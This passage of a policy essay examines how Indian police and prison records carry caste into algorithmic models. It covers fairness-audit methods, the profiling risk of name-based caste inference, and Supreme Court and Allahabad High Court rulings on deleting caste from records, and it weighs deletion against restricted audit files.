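None of these tests can show that a category came from the state. A network can recognise Muslim names by their letters because of the history of Arabic and Sanskrit, without a government list of Muslims. Surnames can likewise indicate caste because families pass them down and marry within the caste. If a model gives a Pardhi settlement a higher score, a prediction test would find the same proxy whether the cause was a colonial register, recent police prejudice or a real difference in crime.

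A model's scores can provide clues to where a category came from. Suppose a caste is on the Scheduled Caste list in one state but not in the neighbouring one, and living conditions are otherwise similar on both sides of the border. If the scores change sharply at the border, the official list is a plausible cause. But police practice and welfare programmes also change at state borders, so a provenance audit would still have to find the form or code that carried the category into the data.

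An auditor's tools can also contain state categories. Vahini and colleagues trained their model on the categories "General" and "Reserved" from exam records, so it reproduces an administrative division. Outkast, a free software package that looks up surnames, uses proportions of SC, ST and "other" from the 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census. Neither would help an auditor find unequal treatment between two OBC castes.

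### The risk of profiling

A program that infers caste for an audit can also be used to list people for surveillance. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi considered this risk for inferring religion and concluded that the benefits should outweigh it. They pointed out that landlords and employers can already recognise a Muslim name, that rioters can read public name lists and that the government has census data.

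Their argument is convincing for a single name but weaker for millions. They reported that their faster programs could classify at least 50,000 names a second. At that rate, classifying one name from each of the 25 million rural households in Uttar Pradesh would take about eight minutes. The census is also a poor comparison, because a police department cannot simply look up a person's confidential return. Software may add even more to what people can already do when the category is caste, because an officer or landlord from another region may not recognise the caste associated with a local surname.

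Outkast's makers have become more cautious. An older description of *outkast* says they offered it so that people could "assess, highlight, and fight unfairness". Its current page on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, says "Do not use Outkast to label people" and warns against using it to fill in missing caste data. *STRATA* (2025), which describes an American program for inferring race, similarly says that such estimates are not accurate enough for decisions about individuals. In the worked example, almost two in five people with the "member" label did not belong to the group. An auditor can correct an average for these errors, but that does not help a person stopped by police because of a wrong label.

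Restricting these packages would offer limited protection, because anyone with a language model can now make a substitute. Dasanaike used 1,200 names labelled by Gemini, at a cost of a few cents, to train a small model that runs on an ordinary researcher's own equipment. The risk from the labelled list an audit produces is easier to manage. An agency that keeps each person's inferred caste beside their address and police record has replaced the caste column it deleted with a less accurate one.

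Auditors can often avoid making such a list. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how many members of a group are in a set of people without needing a reliable label for each person. In the worked example, members make up 25% of the 1,200 people whom the model flagged and about 8% of the 8,800 whom it did not. That implies 300 flagged members and about 700 unflagged ones, so the model flagged 30% of members, which is the correct rate. Quantification still needs evidence about how names relate to caste, and its estimates can be wrong.

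A voluntary survey of flagged and unflagged people could estimate the same two shares from their own answers. It would cost more than running software, and people might reasonably refuse to tell a police department their caste. An independent body could run the survey instead, publish only the totals and destroy the individual answers. Where possible, this is better than inferring caste from names, especially for small communities that the classifiers handle badly.

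### Comparing the tests

The table puts tests that can show unequal treatment or unequal recording above those that show only that information about caste is present.

| Rank and test | What it can establish | Access needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change a name or place | The marker changes the model's output | Ability to run the model | Misses proxies left unchanged; names also suggest class or region |
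| 2. Compare records with a survey | Police record one group's offences more often | Recorded rates by group and an independent survey | Groups may differ in how honestly they answer; small samples |
| 3. Compare flags by inferred group | The model flags one group more often | Model outputs, names and the classifier's error rates | Naming errors may be related to flags |
| 4. Probe the model's internal values | The model contains information about caste, and uses it if removing that information changes the output | Internal values and cases with known castes | The probe may memorise names |
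| 5. Conditional mutual information | A field reveals caste beyond the legitimate predictors | Individual records with caste | The "legitimate" predictors may already reflect caste |
| 6. Predict the deleted column | The remaining fields contain a proxy | Individual records with caste for a sample | The audited model may not use the proxy |

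## Court orders to remove caste from records

Since 2024, Indian judges have ruled on caste entries in Delhi's history sheets, prison registers across the country, and the forms Uttar Pradesh police use for criminal cases. None of the orders mentions AI, but they change what future training data will contain, and some remove the caste labels that auditors need to test for bias.

### History sheets in Delhi

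Police at Jamia Nagar station in Delhi opened a history sheet on Amanatullah Khan, a member of the city's legislative assembly, and proposed to list him as a "bad character". The Delhi High Court refused to quash the file. When Khan appealed, the Supreme Court judges noticed that the file included details of his wife and school-age children, although police apparently had nothing against them. Counsel for the police said the format followed the Punjab Police Rules of 1934.

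Delhi Police then amended its instructions. Under "relations and connections", officers may now name only associates in crime and people who could shelter the suspect. They may name a child only if they have evidence that the child has sheltered or could shelter the suspect. The same instructions tell officers to collect as many phone numbers as possible for the suspect's relatives and acquaintances, and to file Aadhaar numbers, email addresses and social media accounts. The judges described this part as a safeguard, but it also gives entity resolution software more data to match. A cousin who has done nothing wrong could appear in a police search because his number is in someone else's history sheet.

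In *Amanatullah Khan v. The Commissioner of Police, Delhi & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court left Khan's history sheet open but applied the new instructions to it. It also ordered Delhi's police commissioner to appoint a senior officer to review history sheets periodically and delete the names of relatives who turn out to be innocent.

The judges then widened the case on their own initiative. They cited studies alleging that police kept diaries on people from Vimukta communities "based solely on caste-bias", though they said they were unsure how reliable the studies were. They wanted police everywhere to stop making "mechanical entries" about innocent people just because they were poor or came from a Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe or backward community.

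But the judges could not order other states to adopt the Delhi model, because a court has to hear a government before compelling it to act, and no state other than Delhi was a party to the case. The judges also did not know what rules each state had. They therefore told the other states to consider adopting the model within six months, by early November 2024. A state that considered the model and rejected it would arguably have complied.

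### Prison work and habitual offenders

Sukanya Shantha, a journalist at the news site The Wire, reported in 2020 that Indian prisons divided work by caste. She later asked the Supreme Court to strike down the rules that allowed it. Uttar Pradesh's prison manual exempted convicts from degrading work unless they came from a community "accustomed to perform such duties". West Bengal's manual required cooks to be of "suitable caste" and named the castes from which officials should choose sweepers.

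The court struck these rules down in *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India & Ors* (2024). The judges reasoned that such rules are based only on a caste's historical link with a job, not on the prisoner's health, education or ability. They held that making people clean latrines on this basis is forced labour, prohibited by Article 23 of the Constitution, and violates the rights to equality and dignity. They gave every state and union territory three months to revise its prison manual, although lawyers for only eight states had appeared. The judges in Khan's case had declined to issue such an order, but they were recommending a change in police practice, while these judges were declaring existing rules unconstitutional.

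Several prison manuals also used "habitual offender" to mean members of denotified or wandering tribes. The judges ruled that manuals may use the phrase only as the state's own habitual offender law defines it. Rajasthan's definition, as quoted by Supreme Court Observer, is someone who has received at least three prison sentences within five years as an adult. In states without such a law, manuals can no longer use the label. The ruling casts doubt on the prison rules Haryana's cabinet approved in 2025, which define the term again although the state repealed its habitual offender law in 2004.

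The judges also criticised the central government's model prison law of 2023, which defines a habitual offender as anyone "committed to prison repeatedly". That could include someone jailed several times before trial but never convicted. Madhya Pradesh's 2024 prison law has a very similar definition. The judges left the state habitual offender laws in place because nobody had challenged them in this case, but called the classification "constitutionally suspect" and urged states to consider whether they still needed it.

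None of the Supreme Court of India's nine directions requires prisons to recheck prisoners who already have the label. A prison database could therefore contain older entries based on someone's community beside newer ones based on convictions.

### The caste column in prison registers

In its fourth direction, the court ordered prisons to delete the caste column, and any other reference to caste, from their registers of convicts and undertrials (prisoners whose trials have not finished). The request came from the lawyer for an intervenor, a third party the court had allowed to join the case, and not from Shantha. She later pointed out in an article that the court gave no reason in its judgment for granting the request.

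India's national figures on caste in prison begin with this column. An official asks new prisoners for their caste, age and education and writes the answers in a register. The prison sends the information to a state crime records bureau, which passes it on to the NCRB. The latest figures available when the court ruled covered 573,220 prisoners at the end of 2022. According to Scroll's *Deleting caste column from prison records will undermine efforts to address disparities* (2024), Scheduled Castes made up 22.4% of them and Scheduled Tribes 11%, compared with 16.6% and 8.6% of the population in the 2011 census.

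Shantha's lawyers went back to court to protect these figures. In November 2024 the judges clarified that their direction "will not impede the collection of data by the NCRB", as Rediff reported. But the NCRB told the government's lawyer in a letter that it only adds up what the states send, so it would have no caste data once prisons stopped recording caste. The Wire's *Months after Supreme Court orders abolition of caste practices in prisons* reports that the home ministry took several months to pass the clarification on to the states, and that most of them had already stopped recording caste by then. In April 2025 the court gave the NCRB four weeks to file a formal reply.

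States already differed in whether their prisons recorded caste before the ruling. Telangana recorded both caste and sub-caste and planned to continue. Officials in Kerala and Tamil Nadu had instructions to drop the caste column. Maharashtra had removed it years earlier, and Karnataka had never had one, yet the NCRB published caste figures for Karnataka's prisoners. Shantha could not find out where those figures came from. They may be estimates, or officials may collect them another way, so researchers cannot assume they are comparable to Telangana's.

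### Compliance by the states

The Supreme Court opened a new case to check whether governments were obeying the prison judgment. Supreme Court Observer reported that a headcount of the states' lawyers at a February 2025 hearing suggested that only Delhi and Chhattisgarh had not yet filed compliance reports. These reports are weak evidence of change, however, because each state describes its own prisons.

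By November 2026 the case also covered police regulations similar to Madhya Pradesh's, which let a superintendent put someone under surveillance without a conviction. The home ministry had written to all 36 states and union territories about these regulations and about the boards that inspect prisons. According to Daily Pioneer's *SC slams 23 States for silence over discrimination in jails* (2026), 23 had not replied. The judges gave them "one last opportunity", a phrase the court had also used about the compliance reports in January 2025, and threatened to summon their top officials. The next hearing is on 13 January 2027.

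Two years after the deadline in Khan's case, the central government still lacked basic information from most states. It is not clear how many of them considered the Delhi model, or how many prison registers still have a caste column.

### Police forms in Uttar Pradesh

The ruling in the Etawah whisky case, on 16 September 2025, dealt with the police forms. Uttar Pradesh's police chief told the Allahabad High Court that the state had used the national forms since December 1997 and that only the central government or the NCRB could change them. The forms' age would explain why the top income band on the arrest memo starts at just over 3,000 rupees a month. The police chief also argued that caste helps officers distinguish villagers with the same name, that officers did not discriminate, and that victims from Scheduled Castes and Tribes needed to state their caste to receive compensation.

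Justice Diwakar rejected most of this. Policing is a state responsibility under the Constitution, so in his view the state could add or delete boxes as it liked. On discrimination, he thought an officer who wrote down five people's castes when no form required it had already shown that caste was on his mind. He called the practice "identity profiling, not objective investigation". He accepted the point about compensation and allowed an exception for it.

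He then ordered the state to delete both caste boxes from the arrest memo, the box for a victim's caste from the crime details form, and the SC/ST/OBC entry from the police's final report to the court. The state also had to immediately remove the column for accused people's caste from police station notice boards. The box for religion remained on the arrest memo.

Diwakar told police to replace caste with the mother's name, recorded beside the father's. This should identify people much better, because half a village may belong to the same caste but few people share both parents' names. But a model could also use the mother's name as a proxy for caste, as it already could with the father's.

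The exception for cases under the Prevention of Atrocities Act may be too narrow. Diwakar worded it for complainants only, but prosecutors need both sides' castes to prove the Act's main offences. Because he also removed the victim's caste from the crime details form, an officer may have to write it in the free text, where it is harder for researchers to count and for software to remove.

The ruling applies only in Uttar Pradesh, and Diwakar described it as optional for the central government. Within days, the state government ordered police to stop recording caste, kept the exception for atrocities cases, and told officers to leave the caste field in CCTNS blank until its removal. CCTNS rejects forms that are missing a required field, so if caste is one, officers will have to enter something. It is unclear whether the field has since been removed from the software, or how consistently officers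 have followed the order during 2026.

In March 2023 the Supreme Court told courts not to put a person's caste in the title of a judgment. In a later case from Rajasthan, it was surprised to find that both the trial court and the High Court had included it. In 2024 it told every High Court to keep litigants' caste and religion out of the list of parties. These orders apply to the title and list of parties, not the account of the facts, so they would remove only some of the caste names in a collection such as the Hindi bail corpus.

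### Old entries, copies and models

The table shows how far each ruling reaches beyond new records.

| | *Amanatullah Khan* | *Sukanya Shantha* | *Praveen Chetri* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | History sheets | Prison manuals and registers | Police forms and notice boards |
| Who must comply | Delhi Police; other states need only consider it | All states and union territories | Uttar Pradesh |
| Existing entries | A senior officer can delete innocent relatives | "Any references to caste" in prison registers | Notice boards only |
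| Backups and copies in other databases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Models trained on the records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The prison direction covers existing entries most broadly, since "any references to caste" could include those from past years. But it applies only to registers "inside the prisons", so it does not clearly require other agencies to delete caste data that prisons have already sent them. The Uttar Pradesh judgment does not require police to clear the caste field in old CCTNS records or to find copies in tools such as Trinetra. It is not publicly known whether officials have done either.

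A partly empty caste field also causes problems. In a dataset of Uttar Pradesh arrests from 2020 to 2026 used to train a model, the field will often be filled in for the earlier years and mostly blank after September 2025. Developers often fill such gaps through imputation, in which software predicts missing values from the other fields. Here it would guess each person's caste from surnames, parents' names and addresses, and enter the guesses in fields that the state had ordered officers to leave blank. If officers filled in the field only for complainants in atrocities cases, the presence of any entry would suggest that the person belonged to a Scheduled Caste or Tribe.

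None of the three rulings requires anyone to retrain a model or correct a dataset derived from the records. No court elsewhere is widely known to have ordered this because of an inherited label, though a lower court could have done so without attracting much attention. The nearest well-known precedent is a 2021 settlement over consent between the US Federal Trade Commission and Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app. It required Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from the photographs of users it had misled.

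An Indian judge who wanted to go further would first need to know which models had used the records, but for most police tools this information is not public. A more practical first step would be to order each agency to list every system that has received a copy of the records, and which fields it received. The judge could then decide whether to require deletion, retraining or a test for bias.

### The case for deletion

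Diwakar made the fullest argument for removing caste from records. He thought that recording an accused person's caste without a legal reason reinforces prejudice among police and the public and can influence the judge. He also blamed the colonial census for turning fluid groups into fixed administrative categories. His view implies that every form that asks for caste helps preserve those categories.

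His argument is strongest for records that people read before deciding something about a person. A bail judge doesn't need to know that the applicant is a Mali, and displaying suspects' castes on a police station notice board has no obvious use. Deletion also makes misuse harder, because an officer cannot filter a list of suspects by caste if the list doesn't record it, and software that infers caste from names would make mistakes.

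Deleting caste from the files does much less about how people get into them. If a superintendent opens history sheets on Pardhis because they are Pardhis, deleting the word still leaves all of those sheets for a model to learn from. The ruling in Khan's case is better suited to this problem because it is meant to remove people who should never have been in the files. But the senior officer who reviews Delhi's history sheets will struggle to see a pattern by reading them one at a time. To find out whether police open them more readily on one community, the officer would have to count them by community, which requires a record of each person's community or a good substitute.

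The prison judgment contains a similar conflict, because the judges told inspectors to visit prisons regularly and look for caste discrimination but also ordered prisons to delete records that could help prove it. In a hypothetical prison with 200 inmates, 40 are from Scheduled Castes, including 14 of the 20 who clean the latrines. If the register has a caste column, an inspector can work out that 35% of Scheduled Caste prisoners have this job, compared with under 4% of the others. Without that column, the inspector has only a list of 20 names and has to ask the prisoners, who may fear retaliation from staff.

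### The case for keeping the data

Prison researchers and some officials want to keep caste data for this reason. Shrutika Pandey and Siddharth Lamba, both lawyers, argue in their Scroll article that the judges confused erasing records of caste with erasing caste discrimination. They quote Maja Daruwala, chief editor of the India Justice Report, who says discrimination will continue because people can still infer caste from names. Sampath Mandarapu, a senior prison official in Telangana, told Shantha that his state uses the data to see which communities the justice system targets, and that states should collect more of it.

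Both sides cite Ambedkar. Diwakar quoted his description of castes as "anti-national". Pandey and Lamba refer to an essay in which Ambedkar described how high-caste Hindus had opposed counting Untouchables, on the grounds that a list would perpetuate untouchability. Ambedkar argued for an accurate count. He wrote that if Untouchables made no noise, Hindus would feel no shame about the Untouchables' condition and would not care how many there were. These views are compatible, because a person can want caste to disappear and still want to know how many people it harms.

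However, the government can keep the data without publishing it. The NCRB left caste and religion out of its prison statistics for 2016, which it published in 2019. Unnamed researchers who had worked on the statistics alleged to Shantha that the bureau had collected and analysed the figures, then dropped them, mainly to hide the number of Muslim prisoners. After protests, the NCRB restored the figures in a later report. Shantha reports that some prison officials now fear the government will cite the Supreme Court's order to justify withholding them again.

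### Restricted access or a separate file

One compromise is to keep caste in the records but limit who can use it and for what purpose. Shantha's lawyers took roughly this position when they asked the court to protect the NCRB's data, and the judges accepted it in principle. Diwakar's exception for atrocities cases follows similar reasoning. The November 2024 clarification does not specify which official should ask prisoners their caste, how to keep the answer from the staff who assign work, or where to record it, although putting it back in the ordinary register would undo the deletion.

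With a separate audit file, a state could remove caste from its main records and still check for discrimination. The researchers Michael Veale and Reuben Binns suggested in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data that companies need to check their models for discrimination. In an Indian prison, the register could list each inmate's number, name, job and barrack. An outside body, such as a legal services authority, could hold a second file with only each inmate's number and caste. A few times a year, that body would join the two files, count how many people from each caste had each job, publish the totals and delete the joined copy. The same arrangement could work for police arrests or for the people a model flags.

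A separate file has weaknesses. Someone still has to ask prisoners their caste, and prisoners may not believe that the answer will be kept from the warders. Small groups are hard to protect, since a table showing one Kuchbandhiya woman in a ward would identify her to everyone there. A government could also take data from the file later or let another agency use it, so the outside body would need a law that forbids this. Proxies for caste would remain in the ordinary records, and the file would only let an auditor measure their effect.

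A separate file is still the best of these options for police and prison records. Auditors nearly always need to see a person's caste to do their jobs, but officers and warders rarely do outside atrocities cases.

The designer of such a file would also have to choose its categories. The NCRB's published figures sort prisoners into SC, ST, OBC and a residual group, so they cannot show whether prisons treat denotified tribes worse, although both Supreme Court rulings were partly about those tribes. Telangana records sub-castes, which is closer to what an auditor would need.
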